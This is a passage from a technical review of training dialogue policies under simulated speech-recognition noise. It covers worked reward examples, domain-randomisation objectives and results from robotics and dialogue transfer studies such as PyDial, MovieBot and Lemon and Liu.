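Confirming beats eliciting when $1 + 6p > 4$, which means $p > 0.5$. Executing beats confirming when $22p - 12 > 1 + 6p$, which means $p > 0.8125$. The best policy therefore elicits below 0.5, confirms between 0.5 and 0.8125, and executes above that. The common hand-written scheme has the same three bands, but here the boundaries follow from the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong execution were 30 points, as might suit a system that sells airline tickets, the upper boundary would rise to 0.91.

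If the confidence score were calibrated on every line, the system could read $p$ from it. The same two thresholds would then be right on both quiet and noisy lines, and more noise would only make low scores more common. Under these assumptions, varying the noise in training could not improve the policy. It becomes useful when the same score corresponds to different values of $p$ in different conditions.

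### Two channels with the same score

Suppose calls arrive over two channels and the recogniser outputs the same score on both. Its hypothesis is right 90% of the time on the quiet channel, which carries 80% of calls, and 60% of the time on the noisy one.

| Policy | Quiet, $p$ = 0.9 | Noisy, $p$ = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always execute | 7.8 | 1.2 | 6.48 |
| Always confirm | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.04 |
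| Always elicit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Execute if quiet, confirm if noisy | 7.8 | 4.6 | 7.16 |

Across all calls, the hypothesis is right 84% of the time, which is above the threshold for executing. A policy whose only input is the current score should therefore always execute, although this loses 3.4 points per request on the noisy channel. The last policy in the table avoids this loss, but it needs information about which channel the call is on.

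Earlier turns can provide this information. Suppose the system finds out after each request whether its hypothesis was right, because the caller answers a confirmation or objects to the result. The call starts with a 0.2 probability of being noisy. After one misrecognition, Bayes' rule raises this to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The next hypothesis then has a 0.75 chance of being right instead of 0.84, so the policy should switch to confirming. Executing becomes best again only after three correct hypotheses in a row.

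Every call starts without any such evidence, so the average of 7.16 is an upper limit, and the policy's memory doesn't help a caller who makes only one request. After one known result, the best policy averages 6.64 on the next request, and after five it averages 6.84.

Memory helps here only because the channel stays the same throughout the call. If a simulator drew a new channel at every turn, past errors would not predict future ones, and no policy could average more than 6.48. A dialogue simulator therefore has to hold some conditions fixed for a whole call. Roboticists do the same. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) drew masses and friction once per episode but varied sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step.

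### Evidence that policies use their memory

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, using only simulation and randomising 95 parameters. They then compared networks with and without memory on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
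| No memory, randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, not randomised | 51% | 0% | 10 |

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can accumulate evidence about its surroundings. The gap between 67% and 89% is uncertain because there were so few real trials, but the recurrent network also learned faster and did best in simulation. Randomisation made a larger difference than recurrence did.

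Memory alone does not ensure that a policy transfers reliably. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie did not transfer reliably when trained on one version of the physics, but the same networks did when trained on varied physics. A network with memory can also overfit more closely to a single simulator than one without.

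*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) examined what such a memory holds. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's internal state partway through a trial, the next flip slowed down again. They also trained a small second network to predict, from the internal state alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a trial but soon exceeded 80% accuracy, so the policy had stored information about the cube's size without being trained to report it.

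The researchers also changed the physics mid-trial without erasing the memory. The hand then failed more often than after an erasure, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. A dialogue policy would have the same trouble with a caller who walks out of a quiet office into the street. In the two-channel example, a policy that assumed the channel never changes would need four misrecognitions in a row after ten correct hypotheses before it started to confirm.

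Weisz and colleagues describe the same aim for dialogue. They say an ideal policy adjusts to the conditions of the current dialogue as well as to the error rate it was trained with. Chen and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim that adjusting to current conditions requires memory.

### A channel outside the training range

Now suppose the policy trained on these two channels is used on a third, where the hypothesis is right only 30% of the time. Executing earns −5.4 on average, confirming 2.8 and eliciting 4. The policy never elicits, however, because any mixture of the two training channels gives a value of $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9. After a few errors, it acts as if it were on the noisy channel and confirms every request.

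This earns 1.2 points less than eliciting but 8.2 more than continuing to execute. The policy is partly protected because its response to the worst simulated channel also works tolerably on a worse one. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in *EPOpt*, using a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They varied friction, damping and inertia in training but kept body mass fixed. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training.

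The protection depends on the assumption that the system hears answers correctly. Suppose instead that yes and no get through, but the recogniser gets a repeated request right only 30% of the time, as it does the original. Confirming, asking again after a no and executing the second hypothesis now earns about −8.0:

$$-3 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times (-6 - 5.4) = -7.98$$

Eliciting earns −11.4, while executing at once still earns −5.4 and has become the least bad choice. The policy that learned to be careful therefore does worse than one that learned nothing. With these rewards, eliciting and then executing beats executing at once only if the repeat is at least 27 percentage points more likely to be right than the original. The trained policy's response was still reasonable when only the error rate for first requests rose, but it became harmful when the change affected whether asking again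 helps.

### Objectives for training on varied noise

A designer who varies the noise must also decide how to weigh good results in one condition against bad results in another. Let $\xi$ be one simulated condition, such as a particular error rate and calibration, and let $V(\pi,\xi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in that condition. The simulator draws conditions from the training range $\Xi$ according to the probability distribution $\rho$.

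| Method | Objective | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One matched level | $\max_\pi V(\pi,\xi_0)$ | The policy has no reason to learn to tell conditions apart |
| Average over a range | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}[V(\pi,\xi)]$ | Rare conditions count for little |
| Worst case | $\max_\pi \min_{\xi\in\Xi} V(\pi,\xi)$ | One extreme condition can determine the whole policy |
| Worst fraction | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}[V(\pi,\xi)\mid V(\pi,\xi)\le q_\varepsilon(\pi)]$ | Training discards most of the simulated episodes |
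| Gradual widening | Average over $\rho_k$, which widens as the policy improves | Success in simulation sets the width |
| Fitted range | Average over $\hat\rho$, estimated from real data | Needs suitable recordings |

Some simulators, such as the 2017 MovieBot simulator with its matched WER, use a single noise level set to match an average error rate. Matching the average does not reproduce how the noise varies. A single channel with 84% accuracy has the same overall error rate as the two channels in the example, but a policy trained on it would learn to execute every time and not to look for signs of a noisy line.

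Domain randomisation usually optimises the **average over a range** of conditions. Peng and colleagues used this objective in 2017, and *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the same formula. The learned policy depends on how often the simulator draws each condition as well as on the limits of the range. For a policy without memory, executing has a better average than confirming only if more than 71% of simulated calls are quiet. Drawing the two channels equally often would therefore produce a policy that always confirms, and it would lose 0.44 points per request if 80% of real calls were quiet. The simulator can also draw noisy calls too rarely. As *Physical AI* (2026) points out, including the true condition in the range helps little if the simulator almost never draws it.

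The worst-case objective belongs to the robust MDP, in which the environment takes the least favourable transition probabilities from a permitted set. In the two-channel example it favours confirming, which earns at least 4.6 on either channel, while executing can earn as little as 1.2. This choice lowers the average by 0.44 points, which is reasonable if the operator cares about callers with bad lines.

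Optimising for the worst case can lower average performance much more than this. Suppose the designer adds the channel with 30% accuracy to the range because one call in a thousand sounds like that. Confirming now has a worst case of 2.8, so the memoryless policy with the best worst case elicits every request, and its average falls to 4. Such a rare channel would hardly affect average-case training. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give this as the reason domain randomisation can be less conservative than classical robust control. They also describe a compromise called entropic risk, in which adjusting one number moves the objective smoothly from the average to the worst case.

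Memory reduces the conflict between optimising for the average case and optimising for the worst case. Once the policy has identified its channel, executing requests immediately on the quiet channel and confirming them first on the noisy one gives both the best average and the best worst case. But always confirming gives an equally good worst case, so worst-case training alone does not favour skipping the extra question on the quiet channel.

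Rajeswaran and colleagues train the policy on the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of conditions, an objective known as conditional value at risk. In the formula, $q_\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the reward that the policy fails to exceed in that fraction of conditions. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the average, and shrinking it towards 0 approaches the worst case. In the two-channel example, a policy without memory executes if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.69 and confirms if it is lower.

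In each round, their algorithm draws 240 simulated robots, runs one episode on each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest rewards. Starting with a small $\varepsilon$ made learning unstable, perhaps because the policy saw too few good attempts, so they used all the episodes for the first 100 of 200 rounds. They then tested the hopping robot over a grid of physical conditions.

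| Training | Mean reward | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, from the middle of the range | 1,710 | 414 | 646 |
| Whole range, $\varepsilon$ = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| Worst half, $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| Worst tenth, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| Worst twentieth, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Training on the whole range of robots instead of one nearly doubled the mean. Training on only the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst half brought no such benefit, and training on the worst twentieth did worse than training on the worst tenth on all three measures, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

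The algorithm ranks single episodes, which causes a further problem in dialogue because a bad episode may be bad luck. If the policy in the two-channel example always executes, failures on the quiet channel and failures on the noisy one each make up 8% of all requests. Half of the worst episodes would then come from the channel where executing is right. A designer could avoid this by running several dialogues in each condition and ranking the conditions by their averages.

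**Gradual widening.** OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomisation in its work on the robot hand. Each parameter $i$ has its own range, from which the simulator draws uniformly:

$$\xi_i \sim U(\phi_i^{L}, \phi_i^{H})$$

For the policy, both ends of each parameter's range start at a value measured on the real robot, so at first there is no variation. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to one end of its range, draws the others from their own ranges and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step if their average is above an upper threshold, or back if the average is below a lower one. For recognition errors, the range might start at exactly 15% WER and grow to 13–17% once the policy succeeds often enough at 15%.

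OpenAI tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, with a maximum score of 50 successes in a row.

| Training range | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
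| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies with wider automatic ranges had also trained for longer, so the table does not isolate the effect of width. The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with the fixed range and the large automatic range, which had the same training time and settings. They scored about the same in simulation, but the policy with the automatic range did about five times as well on the real hand, so a designer choosing by simulated score would have picked the worse one.

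When OpenAI trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of different widths, those with wider ranges took longer to learn, and all of them learned more slowly than the policy whose range started narrow and grew. NoisyAgent, a method for training language-model agents, also changes the noise on a schedule.

The algorithm widens a range when the policy succeeds in simulation, even if real conditions never reach that far. It varies only the parameters that a designer has listed. Lee warns that with gradual schedules in general, the policy may forget the easier cases unless they keep appearing. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried another automatic method, which chooses the training distribution by maximum entropy and so favours spread. It did about as well as hand-tuned ranges, so its main benefit there was avoiding manual tuning.

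**A range fitted to real data.** Recordings of the real system can show which conditions are plausible. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, choose the distribution that makes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions most probable:

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

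Here $P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the simulator moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ in condition $\xi$. Under certain assumptions, the estimate provably converges to the true condition as the amount of data grows.

Their formula assumes a single real environment and treats every transition separately, which does not suit telephone calls that differ in noise. Turn by turn, a mixture of 80% quiet and 20% noisy calls looks the same as one channel with 84% accuracy. The two differ only in how errors cluster, because a caller whose first request went wrong is more likely to have trouble with the second. A fit for dialogue should therefore compare the probabilities of whole calls $c$, each with its own hidden condition:

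$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \sum_{c} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\Big[\prod_{t} P_\xi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Rajeswaran and colleagues refit the distribution during deployment instead. They started with a distribution far from the target robot's conditions, updated it by Bayes' rule after each episode and retrained the policy. The policy performed well after 11 episodes, whereas learning from scratch on the target robot would have taken more than 20,000.

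### Ranges that are too wide

The two-channel example quantifies the over-caution that Lee warns of when a range is too wide. If a policy cannot tell which channel it is on, quiet callers lose 1.4 points per request when it always confirms and 3.8 when it always elicits.

Experiments on machines show the effect of the randomisation range's width more directly than any on dialogue. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid robot. The robot's forward speed differed from the commanded speed by 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with an intermediate one and 0.27 with a wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow range often improved on no randomisation at all, but widening it could undo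 part of the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the learning algorithm, so a designer cannot simply copy it from another project.

Wide randomisation can make a policy harder to learn as well as more cautious. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) trained a network to imitate an existing controller for an electrical power converter, with randomisation widths from 10% to 100% of a full range. Widths of 30% to 50% gave the best balance. Because the network was copying the controller's decisions, the wider ranges gave it a harder function to learn rather than leading it to choose safe actions as a hedge against uncertainty.

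These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's, in which wider ranges consistently went with better transfer, but OpenAI trained its policy differently. The policy had a memory that it could use to identify the conditions it was in, which reduced the need to compromise between them. The ranges also widened gradually, so the policy met harder conditions only after mastering easier ones, which made learning easier. OpenAI also used far more computation than most projects can, including about 13,000 years of simulated experience for its work on the cube.

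A dialogue policy has less opportunity to use its memory. The robot hand made a decision every 0.08 seconds, so it could gather over a hundred observations in ten seconds. The telephone users in Weisz and colleagues' experiment needed only about six turns per dialogue. In the two-channel example, five known results recovered only about half the gain that knowing the channel would give. Dialogue designers therefore have more reason than roboticists to keep the range narrow, or to give the policy other evidence about the line, such as a direct measurement of background noise. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) takes a related approach in robotics, using a policy that explicitly estimates the hidden physical parameters while it acts.

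For tasks that need precision, Lee recommends first measuring the important properties of the real system and randomising only what remains uncertain. For a dialogue system, this could mean measuring the recogniser's mix of substitutions and deletions on real calls and keeping that mix fixed, while varying the error rate and calibration from call to call. Lee also recommends keeping plausible dependencies between parameters. A simulator that draws error rate and confidence independently would produce many calls in which almost every word is wrong but every confidence score is high. A policy trained on such calls would learn to discount high scores in general.

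### The MovieBot experiment

Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues used the MovieBot rewards to compare learned policies with hand-built rules. One rule executed every request. The better rule chose whether to execute, confirm or elicit by applying fixed thresholds, tuned on the simulator, to the confidence scores of the recogniser and the language understanding component.

Both learned policies used a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. One was a standard deep Q-network (DQN), and the other was a Dueling DDQN, which refines the method by separating the value of a situation from the advantage of each action in it. Each network received the hypothesised intent and slot, the confidence scores, the system's previous action and a window of earlier turns. The researchers tuned the window to two turns for DQN and eight for Dueling DDQN, and trained each method 30 times for 150,000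 steps.

| Policy | Failed executions |
|---|---|
| Rule with tuned thresholds | 6.2% |
| DQN | 7.2% (± 1.3) |
| Dueling DDQN | 5.0% (± 1.7) |

By asking fewer unnecessary questions, the learned policies earned about 40% more reward per turn than the better rule and needed two fewer turns per dialogue. The failure rates are too close to show that either learned policy understood users better.

The researchers gave the rule and Dueling DDQN the same 100 simulated sequences of requests, and only 28% of the resulting dialogues were identical. In one, the user said "recommend a popular movie" and the recogniser returned "popular movies" with a confidence of 0.239. The rule asked for confirmation because the score was low. The learned policy recommended a film straight away, since the lost words did not affect the intent, which had a confidence of 0.769. A single threshold for all requests cannot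 separate recognition errors that affect the intent from those that don't.

When Dueling DDQN did ask a question, it elicited 82% of the time, compared with 61% for the rule, although the penalty for eliciting was twice that for confirming. The simulated user answered an elicitation by repeating the whole original request, so the recogniser could process every word again, but answered a confirmation with only a yes or no. Some of this preference may therefore come from the simulator. A real user might rephrase the request, answer with only the film's title or give up.

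The researchers trained and tested the policies in one simulator with one level of white noise. The policy had no differences in noise between calls to detect, so the eight-turn window could not have helped in the way memory does in the two-channel example. The researchers also did not include a policy trained without noise or test the learned policies at another noise level. Their results show that reinforcement learning can adapt a policy to a known kind of noise better than tuned thresholds can, but not whether the policy transfers to noise it was not trained on.

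## Transfer tests across noise levels and with human users

In a transfer test, researchers train a policy under one set of conditions and test it under another, such as a different error rate, a different simulated user or real people. The main tests of dialogue policies date from 2005 to 2019. They used small systems that filled in slots to find a restaurant, book a flight or answer a question about a film, so their figures do not apply directly to today's language-model agents.

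### Low-noise and high-noise training

A developer usually has to train a policy before knowing how noisy the calls will be or how helpful the callers will be. Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, measured how a wrong guess affects performance. Their system had to fill three information slots. It tracked whether each slot was filled and whether the user had confirmed it, but received no confidence scores. The reward was the probability, in per cent, that the results offered to the user included what the user wanted, minus 5 points per turn. In low noise, a confirmed slot was always right and a filled but unconfirmed slot was right 80% of the time. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figures for high noise.

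The cooperative simulated user responded with probabilities estimated from recorded calls to travel systems. The uncooperative one picked responses at random and was as likely to stay silent as to supply information. Lemon and Liu trained a policy for each combination of user and noise, over about 8,000 dialogues, then tested every policy for 1,000 dialogues in each of the four conditions. The table gives the mean rewards, with the best in each test condition in bold.

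| Test condition | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | **74.72** | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | **50.08** | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | **39.37** |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | **14.40** | 8.93 | 10.22 |
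| Average | 39.24 | 41.76 | 30.62 | 32.36 |

High-noise training gave a better average with both kinds of user, by 2.5 points with the cooperative user and 1.7 with the uncooperative one. Lemon and Liu conclude that developers should train in high noise whatever the conditions of use.

In the first row, with a cooperative user in low noise, the high-noise policy earned 74.72 and the policy trained for those conditions earned 73.66. No policy can beat the optimal one in its own conditions, so the low-noise policy had not finished learning. Two other policies also lost in their own training conditions, and the three shortfalls were 1.1, 1.8 and 4.2 points. These are about as large as the average gains from high-noise training, so at least part of those gains came from better optimisation rather than robustness to noise. High noise may help optimisation because skipping a confirmation lowers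 the reward more, which makes the mistake easier for a learning algorithm to detect.

The same policy may also have been best at both noise levels. If errors in the three slots are independent, all three unconfirmed slots are right 51% of the time in low noise. Confirming one raises this to 64%, confirming two to 80% and confirming all three to 100%. Each confirmation therefore adds at least 12.8 points, while the penalty for a turn is 5. With a cooperative user, the best policy should confirm every slot even in low noise, and Lemon and Liu report that learning generally led to confirming as many slots as possible in the shortest time. A high-noise policy that did the same would lose no reward in low noise. In the two-city example, by contrast, caution lowered the reward at a 5% error rate. The test would have been more demanding with a turn penalty at which confirmation raised the reward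 only in high noise.

Lemon and Liu singled out four comparisons in which the test condition matched the training condition of one of the two policies. Three differences were significant at the 5% level, and the fourth was not (p = 0.37). The significance tests treat the 1,000 test dialogues as the sample, so they show that one particular policy outscored another. They do not show that high-noise training would produce the better policy again from a different random start, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

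The type of user mattered much more than the noise. When tested with cooperative users in high noise, policies trained on cooperative users earned about 50 points, while those trained on uncooperative users earned only 21 to 25. Lemon and Liu write that training on uncooperative users transfers well to cooperative users, but not the reverse. The table offers little support for this claim, since a policy trained on cooperative users scored highest even with uncooperative users in high noise.

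### Clean training and noisy tests

Both of Lemon and Liu's noise levels contained errors, so their experiment cannot show whether training with errors beats training without them. A benchmark built on the PyDial toolkit allows that comparison. In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) defined 18 simulated tasks from three domains and six sets of conditions, with semantic error rates of 0%, 15% and 30%. They trained each learning algorithm ten times per task, for 4,000 dialogues, and averaged the results.

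The table gives success rates when the error rate was the same in training and testing. GP-SARSA estimates the value of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can learn from few examples. The episodic natural actor-critic (eNAC) is a neural network method that adjusts the policy directly. The hand-written policy used fixed rules.

| Domain | Policy | 0% error | 15% error | 30% error |
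|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants, 3 search slots | GP-SARSA | 99.4% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| | eNAC | 94.8% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| | Hand-written | 100.0% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| San Francisco restaurants, 6 search slots | GP-SARSA | 96.1% | 81.6% | 64.2% |
| | eNAC | 94.0% | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| | Hand-written | 98.2% | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Laptops, 11 search slots | GP-SARSA | 89.1% | 68.3% | 44.9% |
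| | eNAC | 91.4% | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| | Hand-written | 97.0% | 89.6% | 76.1% |

Errors reduced success in every domain, and in the larger ones they also made the policies harder to learn. In the laptop domain at a 30% error rate, the rules succeeded in 76% of dialogues, so at least that rate was achievable, but GP-SARSA, trained in the same conditions, reached only 45%. Noise may have helped Lemon and Liu's policies to learn, but it did not help in these larger systems.

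Casanueva and colleagues then trained policies at one of the three error rates and tested them at another. Policies trained with errors performed well on clean input, but those trained on clean input did much worse on noisy input, especially in the two larger domains, and GP-SARSA's performance dropped most. eNAC transferred best in most of these tests. The result supports the first claim, that training with noise helps when the input is noisy, though only in simulation. The two-city example has the same asymmetry, since an over-cautious policy asks an extra question but an over-confident one can fail the whole task.

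However, the benchmark's error model changed with the error rate. Casanueva and colleagues set its parameters, including how much its confidence scores vary, from different recordings at each rate. A policy trained on clean input and tested on noisy input therefore received unfamiliar confidence scores as well as more errors, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

PyDial also applies domain randomisation to user behaviour. At the start of each dialogue it draws 26 parameters that govern such things as how often the user repeats a request, but these experiments did not randomise the error rate. In one set of conditions the parameters came from a different distribution, which produced users who volunteered almost nothing. With laptops and 15% errors, GP-SARSA's success fell from 68.3% with ordinary users to 39.5% with these users, which is lower than its success with ordinary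 users at 30% errors. eNAC hardly changed, going from 76.6% to 75.8%. Each policy was trained and tested with the same kind of user, so GP-SARSA's fall reflects a harder learning problem and not a failure to transfer.

### Wrong values and missing values

An error rate does not measure how much damage the errors do. In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) varied each kind of error separately for a system that books cinema tickets. Slot errors could delete a slot, change only its value, or replace both the slot and its value. Intent errors could change, for example, a request for a cinema into a request for a film title. They trained a policy in each setting and averaged the learning curves over ten runs.

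The policy performed worst when slot values were wrong. It did better when the same share of slots was missing or when both slot and value were wrong, with little difference between those two cases. Raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20% affected performance only slightly, whereas the same increase in slot errors clearly lowered success and lengthened the dialogues.

Li and colleagues suggest that a policy has difficulty detecting a wrong slot value and uses it, so it books the wrong ticket or none. They also suggest that a wrong intent does less harm because the slots often reveal what the user meant. They tested neither explanation. If the first is right, a simulator that mostly deletes words, as MovieBot's audio generator did, gives the policy an easier problem than a real recogniser with the same error rate.

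Li and colleagues also compared their learned policy with hand-written rules when intents and slots were both unreliable.

| Error rate for intents and slots | Learned policy | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 41% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | 76% | 12% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the learned policy kept most of its success as the error rate rose, while the rules lost most of theirs. But the rules failed in 59% of dialogues even without errors, so they were a weak baseline. PyDial's rules, by contrast, beat the learned policies in almost every task in the larger domains. Li and colleagues also trained the learned policy at each error rate before testing it there, so their figures show adaptation to known noise, not transfer to a new level.

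### One training level, many test levels

Weisz and colleagues tested policies under conditions closer to those a deployed system faces. They trained policies for the Cambridge restaurant domain at a semantic error rate of 15% and tested them at rates from 0% to 50%. Success and reward declined steadily as errors increased, with no peak at 15%, which they take as a sign that the policies had not overfitted to the training error rate.

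The steady decline shows that performance did not collapse just outside the training error rate. It is weaker evidence against overfitting, because a policy tuned too closely to 15% could still do better at 5%, where fewer errors make the dialogues easier. The careful policy in the two-city example also earns more at 5% than at 20%, although it asks too many questions at 5%. To detect overfitting, researchers would have to compare the policy at each error rate with one trained at that rate, and Weisz and colleagues did not train such policies.

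The noise did affect which design performed better. Some policies chose among 15 general actions, such as giving information about a restaurant, and left hand-written rules to fill in the details. Others chose among all 1,035 specific actions, including which facts to mention. The larger set had no advantage in tests without errors, but it did better when the policies trained with a 15% error rate. Weisz and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which rely on a belief state that errors make less reliable. A designer who compared the two designs only on clean input could therefore choose the one that performs worse with errors.

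eNAC came far behind the other algorithms here, although it transferred best in most of Casanueva and colleagues' tests. The size of the domain may explain the disagreement. Weisz and colleagues used only the Cambridge restaurants, where GP-SARSA also beat eNAC in the benchmark, and eNAC's advantage appeared in the larger domains.

### Policies tested with people

Weisz and colleagues also tested three of their policies with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The callers had to find a restaurant with given features, and a commercial speech recogniser transcribed what they said. After each of about 900 dialogues, the caller judged whether it had succeeded. The new method, ACER, is an actor-critic algorithm that reuses past dialogues during learning.

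| Policy | Success | Mean reward | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA, 15 actions | 89.7% | 11.29 | 6.61 |
| ACER, 15 actions | 88.7% | 11.39 | 6.42 |
| ACER, 1,035 actions | 89.1% | 11.83 | 5.98 |

All three policies worked well with real speech after training entirely in simulation, but their success rates are too close to rank them. Weisz and colleagues trained all three at a 15% error rate to allow for recognition errors. They did not test a policy trained on clean input, so the results cannot show that the 15% error rate helped.

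In *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) tested a policy with human users before and after further training, but that training did not use simulated noise. They had first trained the policy, a neural network, to imitate an existing restaurant system from 720 recorded dialogues. In separate simulations, 6,000 dialogues of reinforcement learning raised its success by 1% to 8%, depending on the semantic error rate. The gain was generally largest at high error rates, where conditions differed most from the recordings and the policy learned to double-check what the user wanted.

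For the human test, Su and colleagues went back to the imitating network and trained it on 200 dialogues with real people. Its success rate rose from 94.5% to 98.2%. The reported standard errors imply about 110 test dialogues per policy, so the difference is roughly four dialogues and could be chance. Even if the gain is real, it is evidence for learning from people and does not show whether the caution learned in simulation would have transferred.

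Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues used recorded recogniser output in one of their 2019 tests and real people in another. In the first, they trained one MovieBot policy with audio-level errors and one with text-level errors, then ran both through 2,400 simulated dialogues in which the recogniser's output came from real users. Both policies succeeded significantly more often than a baseline that executed every request. The audio-trained policy caught 41% of the turns that the system had misunderstood. The text-trained policy caught 51%, but it also asked more questions.

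Missing about half of the errors need not mean that the policies were badly trained. Executing a request now earned 1 point if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong, a confirmation cost 0.33, and asking for a repeat cost 0.5. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, where $p$ is the probability that the system's hypothesis is right, executing is better than confirming when

$$2p - 1 > 0.17 + 0.5p$$

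which means $p > 0.78$. The best policy would therefore let through any misunderstanding to which it gave a probability below 22%. Catching more errors is an improvement only if the extra questions cost less than the mistakes they prevent.

In the user study, 16 people from the company each held four conversations with MovieBot, one for each combination of policy and noise level. The noise was a recording of people talking, played at low or high volume. Participants rated the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5 after it ended.

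| Background volume | Audio-trained policy | Text-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.38 |
| High | 3.13 | 2.81 |
| Average | 3.09 | 3.09 |

The text-trained and audio-trained policies had identical averages. The text-trained policy scored higher in low noise and the audio-trained one in high noise, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With only 64 conversations, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants did not try the policy that executed everything or one trained without errors, so their ratings do not show whether training with either kind of simulated error made MovieBot better for them.

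### Moving a policy to another simulated user

A policy can fail on new users even when the recogniser has not changed. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues first tested this systematically in 2005, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They built three simulated users from the same 697 recorded conversations with travel systems. The simplest, a bigram model, chose each response from the system's last action alone. The Levin model added some of the normal structure of a conversation, and the Pietquin model added a goal, a memory and a measure of satisfaction. The researchers trained a policy on each simulated user for 100,000 dialogues, then scored each policy by how many of four flight details it obtained and confirmed, with a small deduction for each system action.

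The bigram policy scored 129.9 on the bigram simulated user it was trained on, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system in the recordings, but it scored 62.9 on the Pietquin user. The policies trained on the two better user models did about as well as the bigram policy on the bigram user, so testing only on that user would not have shown a difference between the three.

The bigram policy failed because, in many states, it repeated a detail back as an implicit confirmation without asking a question. The bigram user usually replied to such turns, because some response had followed them in the recordings. The better simulated users, like most people, often said nothing when the detail was right, so the policy wasted turn after turn waiting for a reply.

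All three policies also shared a fault that switching between these users could not reveal. They opened by asking for all four details at once, and requested on average over 90% of the missing details in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues' 2006 survey gives an example in which a system asks for the route, date, time, airline and seat in a single turn, and a simulated user answers every part. None of the simulators represented how people respond to so many questions, or how much harder a long answer is to recognise. Testing on a second simulator can expose only weaknesses that the two simulators do not share.

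Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also tried an evaluation without a simulated user. They measured how closely the system's actions in 643 real dialogues agreed with each learned policy, and whether closer agreement went with a higher score. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. The policies rank in the same order as the quality of their simulated users. But the correlations are too weak to predict how a policy would perform with callers, particularly one that opens with a question none of the recorded systems used.

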